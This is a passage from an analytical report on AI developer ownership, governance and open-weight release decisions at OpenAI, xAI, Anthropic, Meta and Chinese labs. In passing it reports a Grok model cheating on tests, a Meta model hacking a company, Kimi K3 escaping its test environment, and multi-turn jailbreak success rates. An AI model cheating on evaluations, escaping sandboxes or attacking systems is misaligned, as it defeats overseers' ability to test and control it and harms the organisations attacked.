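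Critics also doubt the nonprofit's independence, because nearly all its directors sit on the company's board as well. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that with such overlap "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The campaigner Robert Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the company. Kolter's later testimony weakens Weissman's claim a little.

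Delaware required that, within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors not sit on the company's board, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Kolter was the first such director. In September 2026 the nonprofit appointed the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who observes the company's board without a vote. His appointment appears to meet Delaware's requirement, though California's text asks for a "current" director to step back, and Christiano was new.

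OpenAI added to its safety documents without strengthening them. In May 2026 it published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's SB 53 and European rules. Not For Private Gain describes it as a diluted version of OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework. The older framework also applies to models that OpenAI uses only internally and commits the company to stop development at the most dangerous capability levels, but OpenAI risks legal penalties only for breaking the newer one. As of September, OpenAI had not updated the older framework since April 2025, so it still described a corporate structure that no longer existed.

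In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under a research executive, Mia Glaese, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, counted this as the second such reorganisation in less than two years. The first happened before OpenAI's new corporate structure existed, so the structure may not be the cause of the second. Putting safety staff inside research could give them more influence over how OpenAI trains models, or less freedom to object. The Hugging Face attack came within days but reflects decisions made before the change, so it can't show which happened.

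Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now competes with it, asked a federal court to undo its restructuring, remove Altman and award up to $150 billion. On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the claims. The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* reports that the jury took less than two hours and that Musk promised to appeal. The restructuring therefore stands, but the court has not decided whether OpenAI's founders were entitled to turn a charity's work into a business of this size.

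### xAI

Musk was in charge of xAI through each change of owner and could order or stop a release at every stage, so the case separates a change of owner from a change of control. He founded the company in 2023 as a public benefit corporation. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had given up that status by May 2024, before any merger. In March 2025 Musk combined xAI with X, his social network, and in February 2026 SpaceX bought the combined company. SpaceX listed its shares in June, raising $75 billion according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and in July xAI became SpaceXAI.

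xAI's publication record doesn't follow the changes of owner. It released the weights of Grok-1 in March 2024 and those of Grok 2.5 in August 2025, five months after the merger with X. It drafted a safety framework in February 2025 and completed it in August. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report and published one the following month.

Staff left xAI around the time of the mergers. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder, resigned in August 2025 to start an investment firm that would support safety research. Two more co-founders left in February 2026, days after SpaceX announced its purchase of the company. The Verge quoted a former employee who called safety a "dead org" at xAI, but that complaint was about how Musk had run the company before the purchase.

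The merger with X probably affected safety more than SpaceX's purchase did, because it put the model and its largest audience in one company. In January 2026 people used Grok to make sexualised images of real women and children and posted them on X. The company restricted the feature after regulators in several countries objected. A separate owner of X would have had its own reputation to protect, and could have blocked the images or dropped Grok.

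SpaceX was worth about $1.77 trillion at its offer price. If its AI unit was still worth $250 billion, as it was in February, it made up about a seventh of the company. Revenue from rockets and satellites could allow SpaceX to take its time with Grok, much as advertising revenue paid for DeepMind's research. Gray Swan found that Grok 4.7 cheated in half of its test runs, which suggests that SpaceX has not used its money that way so far.

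### Investors that don't own the company

According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares in Anthropic that generally become ordinary voting shares if sold to an unrelated buyer. While they hold the shares, neither company can use them to elect a director who wants a model released sooner.

Cloud companies that invest in Anthropic have influence because of what it buys from them. Investment and purchases often come in the same deal. Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025) reports that in November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing power from Microsoft. Anthropic promised Microsoft at least six dollars for each dollar Microsoft agreed to invest. A cloud company can't vote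 for an early release, but it controls when new computing power arrives, and it can promote a rival's model in its marketplace.

OpenAI's history gives two examples of this kind of influence, the Bing test in India and the job offers of November 2023. Both times, Microsoft was OpenAI's main investor and its only large supplier of computing power. Anthropic is less exposed because it buys computing power from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX, each of which would lose a large customer if it pushed too hard. No public evidence shows that any of them has pressed Anthropic to release a model, but such pressure would be private, so the lack of evidence proves little.

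The law on such stakes is also unsettled. SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026) reports that the judge dismissed Musk's main claims but left open whether OpenAI and Microsoft broke antitrust law in how they raised money. A ruling against them could make investors' stakes in several competing developers much harder to defend.

### Hiring a start-up's staff

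A company can also absorb a rival without buying it. It pays the start-up a licence fee for its technology, which compensates the start-up's investors, and hires the founders and most of the researchers. The start-up continues to exist legally. Later deals followed the model of Microsoft's March 2024 deal with Inflection. Competition authorities find such deals harder to review because no shares change hands. However, the British regulator decided that year that the Inflection deal counted as a merger, and then cleared it.

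In July 2023, Inflection was one of seven companies that promised the White House to test their models before release and share safety information. Eight months later its founders were running Microsoft's consumer AI business, and the promise stayed with Inflection, which no longer competed at the frontier. Little changed in this case because Microsoft had made the same promise, but an acquirer that had promised nothing would not inherit the start-up's commitments through a deal like this. In an ordinary purchase, the buyer at least takes over the company's contracts.

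Staff-hiring deals can also change the hiring company. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and put Scale's chief executive in charge of Meta's AI work. Meta turned away from open weights for a time afterwards, though it had other reasons to reconsider.

Most purchases by frontier developers are much smaller and don't reduce the number of frontier developers. *Staying the Course* (aicentral, 2026) counted eight by OpenAI in 2025 and seven more by mid-April 2026, while Anthropic made two and one in the same periods. Some still affect openness. In April OpenAI bought Promptfoo, whose software companies use to test AI applications for weaknesses. Customers who relied on it to compare OpenAI's models with a rival's now depend on OpenAI for that comparison. OpenAI also hired the creator of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. Outsiders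 can usually keep using such software under its licence, but the developer now pays the people who decide what it will do next.

### Anthropic's trust after the listing

The members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial interest in the company, but before the listing outsiders could not tell how much power the trust had. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish it, and that Anthropic had not published the terms. The trust agreement was still private in October 2026, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026).

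The listing forced the company to disclose some of this. The trust holds one share that elects four of the seven directors, and public shareholders can't outvote it. Its hold on the fourth seat is weaker because, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust can't fill that seat without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. The founders can control the committee because Nasdaq exempts companies with a majority holder from its rule that independent directors handle nominations.

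The trust could therefore end up with three directors against three, as it already has once. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, recorded that the trust's appointees became a majority of the board in April 2026. By early October one of their seats was vacant, which left three directors on each side, and Amodei, as chief executive, broke ties under the rules at the time. If that rule survived the listing, the founders could gain the deciding vote by refusing to agree on a fourth trust director.

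| Question | Can the trust decide it? |
| --- | --- |
| Who fills three of the seven seats | Yes |
| Who fills the fourth of its seats | Only with the nominating committee's consent |
| Whether to dismiss Amodei | Not directly, but a majority of directors could |
| General shareholder votes | No, the founders hold 50.1% |
| Whether to release a particular model | Not directly |

Even the trust's existing powers may not be final. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if enough employees join them, and that the trust will run the company only once enough founders have left. He also thinks the trust's members look suited to good corporate governance but not especially to AI safety. The trust seems to constrain outside investors but only weakly constrain the founders, so Anthropic's release caution in the next few years will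 depend mostly on the seven founders, who already run the company.

The listing adds pressures that no vote can block. Analysts compare results every quarter, and employees can see in the daily share price what a delay might cost them. Most existing holders must keep their shares for up to 180 days, until mid-May 2027, and the founders for up to a year. After that, staff who disagree with a release can sell and leave more easily, but a falling share price will give those who stay a reason to want new products. The 2023 episode at OpenAI suggests that employees with shares to sell can have more influence than directors.

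Amodei promised on the day of the listing that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident in its systems and would not bend to business pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The promise is weak evidence because he was selling shares at the time. The prospectus carries more legal weight, since investors can sue over misleading statements in it. It warns that Anthropic may delay or abandon opportunities for its public purpose, which makes it harder for shareholders to complain if the company does so. thezvi thought the document played down Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety and implied that the company would slow down only if the whole industry did.

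Anthropic then delayed its next training run on its own. That favours founder control, because a company whose public shareholders chose the board would have found the decision harder. But the delay came in Anthropic's first two weeks as a listed company, when it had more than $200 billion available and the best public model already on sale. SpaceX, listed since June, is no better a guide, because Musk controls the votes there too.

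### Which effects recur

Most of what happened after a change of owner happened at only one or two of the three developers.

| Effect | DeepMind | OpenAI | xAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal independence or public-benefit status weakened | Yes, Google refused autonomy | Partly, the nonprofit kept control of the board but gave up most of the shares | Yes, but before any merger |
| Fewer details published | Yes, 11 years after the purchase | Yes, starting before the investment | No clear change |
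| More safety documents | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safety staff left | Few | Many, in several waves | Some |
| Someone outside management delayed a release | Not known | Twice formally | Not known |

The clearest recurring pattern is the weakening of legal limits. It happens because a developer that accepted limits on investors when it needed trust more than money renegotiates them once it needs money more. OpenAI's nonprofit once controlled a company whose investors had capped returns, and it now controls one that can offer ordinary shares. The controls that survived had someone outside the company to defend them. California and Delaware had legal authority over OpenAI because it began as a charity, whereas DeepMind's founders had only Google's promises.

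All three published more safety documents afterwards, but so did developers whose owners stayed the same, so government influence and imitation of other developers are more likely reasons. The effect on publication is harder to judge, because DeepMind and OpenAI both became more secretive as their models grew more capable and valuable, and probably would have done so under any owner that had to sell them. Safety staff left repeatedly mainly at OpenAI, where disputes over the company's direction continued through every change in its structure.

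Developers have also changed policy without a new owner. In February 2026, nine months before the listing, Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to halt work. By April 2025, half a year before the restructuring, OpenAI had cut the time it gave its testers. Meta has changed its policy on open weights while Zuckerberg held voting control. These changes followed rivals' positions more closely than changes in share ownership.

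Three findings rest on one case each. Google's ownership of DeepMind is the only long example of a rich owner paying for research without rushing out products, and this lasted only until Google had a serious rival. OpenAI's committee is the only outside body with a veto known to have delayed a model. OpenAI's board is the only one to have dismissed the head of a frontier developer, and the decision was reversed in November 2023, so nobody knows whether a better prepared board would have held out.

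If OpenAI and Anthropic merged, OpenAI's nonprofit would have to approve the change of control, after 21 days' notice to California, and Anthropic's founders would have to give up or share their 50.1% of the votes. The merged company might keep OpenAI's safety committee, Anthropic's trust, both or neither. The attorneys general could use their agreement with OpenAI to insist on keeping the committee, but no public authority has a similar agreement with Anthropic about the trust. The trust's survival would depend on the founders, the trustees and the terms of the unpublished trust agreement.

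## Why developers open or close their models

Meta published the weights of its best models until 2025, kept the next one closed in April 2026, and published weights again in October. Mark Zuckerberg controlled the company the whole time, so a change of control can't explain the reversals. Meta's position relative to its rivals and its plans for making money from AI did change.

### What a developer gains and gives up

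A developer earns nothing directly from downloads, but publishing weights can benefit it in other ways. It hurts rivals, because customers won't pay much for a closed model that is barely better than a free one. It also encourages people to use the model. The Indian Express' *Meta’s open-weight gambit points to AI’s changing global play* describes a contest over whose open-weight model programmers everywhere will build on by default, and the winner gains influence over technical standards. Many researchers like to publish their work, so a more open company may also recruit them more easily.

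A company short of chips has a further reason to open its model, because other firms can then host it for customers the company couldn't serve itself. In Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, calls this "an amplifying effect".

Developers also have reasons to keep their models closed. Once a developer releases a model's weights, other companies can host the model without having paid to train it, and so can charge less than the developer. Rivals can train on the model's outputs without limit, and the developer can't withdraw the model if it turns out to be dangerous.

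A rough calculation shows how the commercial reasons balance. Customers pay for a closed model only to the extent that it beats the best one they can download. Let *d* be that margin, in points on a benchmark index, and *m* the developer's yearly income from each point. If it publishes the weights, it keeps only a share *k* of that income. In return it gets *B*, the yearly value to it of wider use, easier recruitment and weaker rivals. Opening pays when

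B > (1 − k)md, or d < B/((1 − k)m)

If each point were worth $200 million a year, the developer kept a quarter of that after opening, and *B* were $600 million, it should publish any model less than four points better than the best free one. In late November Claude Fable 5.2 led the best open-weight model by 18 points on the Artificial Analysis index, so at these invented rates Anthropic would give up $2.7 billion a year by publishing Fable. If a follower published a free model five points better than the current best open-weight one, Anthropic's lead would shrink to 13 points and it would lose $1 billion a year, while the follower would bear none of that loss.

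The formula therefore implies that followers should open their models and leaders should keep theirs closed. It also implies that a company should open even good models if it hardly sells access to them, which makes *m* low, or if it lacks the chips to serve its customers. A developer should publish an old model once it has a better one to sell, and a follower that catches up should stop publishing its models.

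Leading developers have a safety reason as well as a commercial one to keep their weights closed, because the most capable models are also the most useful to criminals. A leader that does so may be motivated by profit, caution or both.

### Meta's reversals

Meta launched its Llama models in 2023 and made most of its money from advertising. Zuckerberg explained the company's early openness in 2024 by saying that "releasing Llama doesn't undercut our revenue, sustainability, or ability to invest in research" the way it does for companies that sell access to their models, according to *Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models*.

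Llama 4 disappointed users in April 2025. Its Maverick version scored 18 on the Artificial Analysis index, far behind the leaders. Meta hired Alexandr Wang from Scale AI to rebuild its AI work. That July, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta had to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Fortune, 2025).

The new team's first model, Muse Spark, came out on 8 April 2026 with closed weights. It scored 52, behind only Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026). Meta stopped publishing its weights when it caught up, as the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* attributes the decision to Meta's need to start recouping its spending on data centres and staff. Wang said the company planned to open later versions. In July, Meta began charging for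 access to its models for the first time, so Zuckerberg's 2024 argument about revenue no longer applied.

Meta's paid model had little advantage over free alternatives. *Meta Sparks A Price War* reports that Muse Spark 1.1 only tied with Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on the index. On 10 August Meta promised to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. It also released Muse Glimmer, a small open-weight model it had trained to imitate Muse Spark. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026) scores Glimmer at 35 and Muse Spark 1.2 at 57.

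Zuckerberg gave a political reason for the change. In an essay, he argued that the biggest risk from AI was one entity having too much control (Axios, *Zuckerberg*, 2026) and that powerful AI should be "broadly distributed" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*, 2026). He opposed restrictions on foreign open models and wanted Washington to help American ones beat them. Nolan's *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (2026) suggests that Meta was also trying to regain momentum, reassure investors and give the government a reason to support it. The essay appeared days after a Meta model hacked another company (Chan and Ortutay, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, 2026).

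Commercial motives explain the timing better than concern about concentration, which was just as much of a risk in April, when Meta closed its weights. Zuckerberg also promised that Meta's board would approve the safety criteria for releases and check that each release met them. He holds enough votes to elect that board, so the promise adds little independent control.

Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, a version of Muse Spark 1.2, on 15 October, when it already had newer models to sell. It had released Muse Spark 1.3 in September without deciding whether to open it, and three days before publishing the weights it had announced two stronger closed models, Wonder and Wonder Full, according to The Straits Times' *Meta unveils new ‘open’ AI model to rival Chinese competition*.

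Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters and can run on two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers. Meta called it the most capable American open-weight model and claimed it rivalled the leading Chinese ones. The Indian Express reports that Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8 all scored higher on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests AI agents on coding tasks. Eight days later Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked fourth among all models and expected to lead the open-weight ones.

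Meta's choice of licence also reflects the strength of the model. It released Glimmer under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that allows almost any commercial use. It wrote its own licence for the much stronger Muse Spark Open, with "limited commercial terms" that let many programmers use the model free of charge.

### Meta's biological-risk tests

Meta's safety tests raise a harder question about the October release. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, almost three weeks after the model came out, covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Meta tested Muse Spark on science questions and laboratory problems, then on the obstacles that make chemical and biological weapons hard to build. The testers could not rule out that the model would materially help an attacker, so they rated it "high risk" for these weapons before safeguards.

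Meta then trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, set up systems to detect people who kept making them, and monitored suspicious users over time. With these safeguards, it lowered the rating to "moderate or lower". On one set of biology requests, the finished product, Muse Spark, refused 98%, compared with 75% for GPT-5.4 and 59% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But in broader tests of banned requests, automated attackers that adapted over several messages succeeded 45% of the time against Muse Spark, compared with 32% against Claude Opus 4.6.

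Two of the three safeguards depend on Meta running the model. Meta can't detect or monitor a user who has downloaded the weights, and a skilled user can train the refusals away. Meta put Muse Spark Open through additional safety training and said the model met the company's thresholds for release. But Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* defines "high risk" by a model's capabilities, which refusal training doesn't reduce. In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta left the detailed results to a separate model card and promised a full evaluation report later, so it again released a model before its full safety report.

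Meta could argue that the release added little danger because criminals already had similar models. Its April tests partly support this. Muse Spark scored 50.0 on the obstacles to biological weapons, while the best of three unnamed open-source models scored 56.3. They tied at 92.0 on carrying out a plan, but Muse Spark was ahead on chemical weapons, 66.7 to 53.3. The argument is reasonable for one release. However, each new open model becomes the standard of comparison for the next, so a series of small steps could make very dangerous models public.

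### OpenAI after DeepSeek

In January 2025, DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that reasons step by step before answering, four months after OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1. Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* reports that Nvidia's share price fell almost 20% and that Chinese companies rushed to use R1. Altman wrote on Reddit that month that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source, though he added that not all his colleagues agreed.

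OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and a smaller version, on 5 August 2025. It gave up little by doing so, because the larger one performed about as well as o4-mini, a small model it had been selling since April, and it launched the much stronger GPT-5 two days later. This fits the formula, since OpenAI had reasons to match DeepSeek and could do so without opening its strongest model.

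Altman had delayed the release in July for more safety tests, because nobody can take back published weights. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI retrained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, as an attacker could. The altered model still did worse than OpenAI's closed o3, which the company had rated below its "high" threshold. It may have been slightly better at biology than existing open models. OpenAI was testing its own model, but these were the right tests, because they didn't assume that the model would keep refusing harmful requests after people downloaded it.

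### The Chinese developers and their chips

Kimi K3 shows how a chip shortage can encourage openness. Three days after unveiling the model in July 2026, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers because it couldn't serve them. A week later it published the weights. Willison (2026) noted that seven companies were already offering K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. In the formula's terms, publishing the weights lost Moonshot little income because it didn't have the chips to serve those customers itself.

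Moonshot did try to keep some of the hosts' revenue. Under K3's licence, a company that sells access to AI models must make a separate agreement with Moonshot if it earns more than $20 million a year. The newsletter Interconnected called this threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models passes it. Moonshot also charged $15 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that K3 generated, up from $4 for its previous model, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Most of the OpenRouter hosts charged the same price for input, which suggests the licence limited the price competition that usually follows the release of open weights.

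Alibaba has alternated between closed and open releases. It kept Qwen3-Max closed in 2025, then published the weights of its successor, Qwen3.8-Max, in August 2026. *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Alibaba and the start-up MiniMax wanted to cut costs and remove barriers for users by opening their models. On 16 November Alibaba released Qwen4-Max without weights (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). It plans to open only the smaller Qwen4 models.

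Qwen4-Max ranked first on only four of the 16 benchmarks that Alibaba published, according to PyTorchKR's *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra or Kimi K3.1 beat it on the others. Alibaba may have closed the model because it has a large cloud business and can serve paying customers itself.

Politics may also have influenced Alibaba's decision. In October, China's commerce ministry proposed a ban on exporting AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure, and possible limits on deploying "world-leading" language models abroad. Ding and Anderson connect the decision to these plans in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. But AsiaOne reported the same month that the draft would simplify licensing for open-source exports, which should have encouraged Alibaba to open the model.

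Other Chinese developers still open their best models but take more precautions first. Z.ai reviewed GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before publishing the model in August. Moonshot reduced the offensive hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Tencent did the same with Hy4.

Chip shortages also limit the models these companies can publish. Z.ai has reportedly pushed back its release calendar, and DeepSeek is adapting its software to Huawei's chips. Tom's Hardware puts Huawei's next AI chip at 2 petaflops, a measure of calculating speed, and Nvidia's Rubin at 35 to 50. American export controls may therefore have encouraged Chinese developers to open their models while making those models worse. Kyle Chan thinks the controls explain only part of the preference for openness. If he is right that they explain part of it, a Chinese developer that obtained plenty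 of chips would have more reason to close its weights.

| Model | Released | Position | Weights | Fits the prediction? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 4, Meta | April 2025 | Far behind the leaders | Open | Yes |
| gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI | August 2025 | Well below OpenAI's best | Open | Yes |
| Muse Spark, Meta | April 2026 | Fourth | Closed | Yes |
| Qwen3.8-Max, Alibaba | August 2026 | Behind the American leaders | Open | Yes |
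| Muse Spark Open, Meta | October 2026 | Behind Meta's newer models | Open, with limits | Yes |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot | October 2026 | Fourth | Open | Only because of chips |
| Qwen4-Max, Alibaba | November 2026 | Behind several rivals | Closed | Only because of Alibaba's cloud |

Muse Spark and Kimi K3.1 Pro both ranked fourth at launch, but one developer opened its model and the other didn't. A developer's ability to sell access seems to matter as much as its model's rank. Rank better explains the choices within a single company. Meta and OpenAI gave away models only when they had better ones to sell or had fallen behind. xAI did the same, publishing Grok 2.5 after it had released Grok 4.

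If Meta merged with a leading developer, the merged company would have less reason to publish weights than Meta does. A merger of OpenAI and Anthropic would remove fewer open models, because neither publishes the weights of its best models.

### Bostrom on openness and racing

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that openness is mostly good in the short run, because software costs almost nothing to copy and more people can use it. He worried about the period when developers are close to building very advanced AI. If everyone can use the leader's methods as soon as it publishes them, the leader can't get far ahead. A developer with a narrow lead can't stop for safety work without losing it, so it may drop any precaution that slows it down. But sharing also makes it less likely that one small group will control the technology.

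In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader's safety level rises in proportion to its lead. If openness halves that lead, a leader that would have chosen a safety level of 0.8 chooses 0.4.

Bostrom thought it was plausibly good for developers to share safety techniques and be open about their goals, but that sharing source code, scientific findings and perhaps information about capabilities could make the race between them closer. Releasing weights falls somewhere in between, because it lets a follower use a model and train on its outputs but doesn't reveal how to build the next one.

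Gan's model suggests that complete openness would slow the AI race, but developers are only partly open. A leader can gain a few months by keeping its newest work private, and its followers can use what it published earlier to stay close behind, so both have reason to hurry.

Events since 2025 support both halves of Bostrom's argument. After R1 came out, Altman wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". *Recent open weights model launches* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) shows that by late April 2026 three Chinese open-weight models were within two points of one another on the Artificial Analysis index, and the best of them were six points behind GPT-5.5. One would expect the three to score this closely if the open developers learned from each other, though they could have reached the same level separately.

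Use has also spread beyond a few large companies. Google, Meta and OpenAI together had up to 60% of downloads on Hugging Face at the end of 2022. In 2025, Chinese developers had 44% of the downloads of popular new models and American developers had 28%, according to The Decoder's *China wins the open model race*. Many of those models are small, however, and a large share of downloads doesn't give a company control of the most capable systems.

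### Whether open weights help governance

Zuckerberg's argument against concentration has supporters with no stake in Meta. Fight for the Future (2026), a campaign group that has worked to destroy Meta's business model, said it "unfortunately" had to agree with him that open-source AI protects people against control by oligarchs. The best recent example in support of his argument is from June 2026, when Anthropic disabled its two most advanced models after an American export control order. No company or government could have switched off a model that customers had already downloaded. People who fear a single gatekeeper see that as a strength, while those who want someone to be able to stop a dangerous model see it as the main problem.

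Supporters of open and closed models can both cite Kimi K3. When AISI tested it, the model broke out of its test environment but did not try to attack other companies' websites. Anyone can run such a test on an open-weight model and publish the result without the developer's permission. But Moonshot could not withdraw K3 from people who had downloaded it, whereas OpenAI could halt the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September because it controlled every copy.

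Criminals also use open weights. According to Ding and Anderson, the security firm CrowdStrike said in October 2026 that hackers had used a DeepSeek model to attack organisations in 14 countries. A developer that keeps its model closed can notice a pattern of attacks or block an account. Defenders benefit from open weights too, since a security team can use an open model for work that a closed one might refuse.

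Leaving dangerous material out of a model's training is more promising than adding refusals afterwards, because users can train refusals away but would have to find the missing data and pay for the training to restore the knowledge. Xiaojian Li, who founded the Chinese safety company Fangcun AI, thinks leaving out material on cyberattacks balances cost and effectiveness well but says no method can remove all the risk. This approach probably works better for biology than for hacking, because it is hard to make a model good at finding and fixing software faults but bad at exploiting them.

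Whether opening a model does more good than harm therefore depends on what the model can do. For most models, the benefits of outside study and freedom from a gatekeeper probably outweigh the harm, because criminals gain little that they couldn't get elsewhere. For a model that could substantially help someone build a biological weapon, the harm from a single misuse could outweigh those benefits. Outsiders could still study such a model if its developer gave them access.

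### Access for selected users

Developers can also release a model only to selected users and keep its weights private. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, citing the model's hacking ability. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access only to chosen organisations, which were to use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. Commercial motives don't easily explain the decision, since Anthropic gave up sales to everyone else, but the announcement was good publicity and the company was short of computing power that year.

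Independent evidence partly confirms Anthropic's reason. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws but showed no clear practical gain in finding them.

The programme was meant to give defenders a head start, and how long that lasts depends on how quickly other developers catch up. Z.ai openly released GLM-5.3, the model that turned Firefox fixes into working attacks, in August, four months after Mythos Preview. Defenders have perhaps half a year, based on Epoch AI's estimate of the gap in hacking skills. Repairs were slow, and Infosecurity Magazine reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI listed 217 as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to the software's maintainers.

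A merger of the leaders would not lengthen this head start, because the head start depends on the gap between them and the open-weight developers. Who chooses the users also matters. Anthropic picked the organisations, so one company decided who could protect themselves first. A government agency or an industry body could make that choice instead.

Anthropic restricted the ability only briefly. On 9 June it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Such a safeguard works only while the developer runs the model, so a developer can use it to move from restricted to general access, but not to open weights.

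### Weights without disclosure

Developers can release more model weights while disclosing less about the models. The Decoder reports that nearly 80% of popular models on Hugging Face came with information about their training data in 2022, but only 39% did in 2025. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Scientific American that people often confuse open weights with open source. An open-source model should come with enough code and information for outsiders to study and change the whole system, though researchers still dispute how much a developer has to disclose about training.

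Commercial incentives explain the difference. Publishing weights attracts users, but publishing training data and methods mostly helps rivals build their next model, and a list of data sources could also invite copyright suits. A developer that trails the leaders therefore has good reason to publish its weights and keep its methods secret. In 2025, Meta was still an open-weight company, but it ranked below Anthropic and Google on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, even though both keep their best models closed. Closed developers have also grown more secretive. Google DeepMind, for example, has lengthened its delays before publishing research.

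The European Union's AI Act treats openness partly as a substitute for disclosure. Developers of open-source general-purpose models don't have to prepare the technical documentation that other developers must keep for regulators and give to companies that build on their models. They must still publish a summary of their training data and follow a copyright policy. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations. Frontier models fall into this category (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*).

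Under guidelines the European Commission published in 2025, a licence with commercial restrictions doesn't count as open source either. The exemption therefore gives frontier developers almost no reason to publish weights, but they also can't use open weights to avoid documenting a frontier model. Meta would probably have to document Muse Spark Open in full because of its licence alone.

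## One developer or several: oversight, security and power

Full consolidation would leave one developer. Some proposals for governing advanced AI aim for this, either by merging all the American developers into one project or by closing every project except the leader's. Both would need the US government's help. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compare one project with several in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which they call a rough research note. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most work at least as well as people, and by "Western" they mostly mean American. Their comparison covers racing between American developers, racing with China, theft of model weights and concentration of power.

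### Racing at home and with China

A single project would have no American rival to lose customers to if it paused for safety work. Forethought expects this benefit to be smaller than it looks, because teams inside a large project can race each other too, and the government could regulate several developers instead of merging them. Competition also gives developers reasons to look for faults in each other's models and to publish safety research, and a single project would lack those reasons. The fair comparison is therefore between a single project and several well-regulated developers, though the essay's conclusion would change if good regulation never arrived. That possibility has become more of a concern since 2024, because Congress has still not passed a law on the pace of development.

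The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. A larger American lead would give the United States more time to slow down later, and a single project could extend the lead by pooling computing power. Goldstein and Salib estimate that the computing power needed for a given performance halves every eight months. At that rate, five equal developers that put all their computing power into one training run would have five times as much as each has alone, which is equivalent to roughly 19 months of better methods. But if China's six leading developers merged in response, they would gain about 21 months, and the American lead would shrink slightly. Real developers are unequal and use much of their computing power to serve customers, so the gains would be smaller on both sides.

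A merged project might also lose time to bureaucracy, or to Chinese attempts to hold it back, such as a blockade of Taiwan. A government that had created the project to beat China would find it politically hard to pause, however large its lead. Nobody Qian spoke to in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough, which suggests that this is a serious problem.

### Stealing the weights

Someone who stole a frontier model's weights could run it without safeguards and without spending the billions its developer did. A single project would have fewer systems to defend, more money to defend them with and probably the government's best protection. It would also be a more valuable target, so attackers might try harder and start earlier. Some weak points, such as staff and buildings, grow in number with a project's size, however many projects there are.

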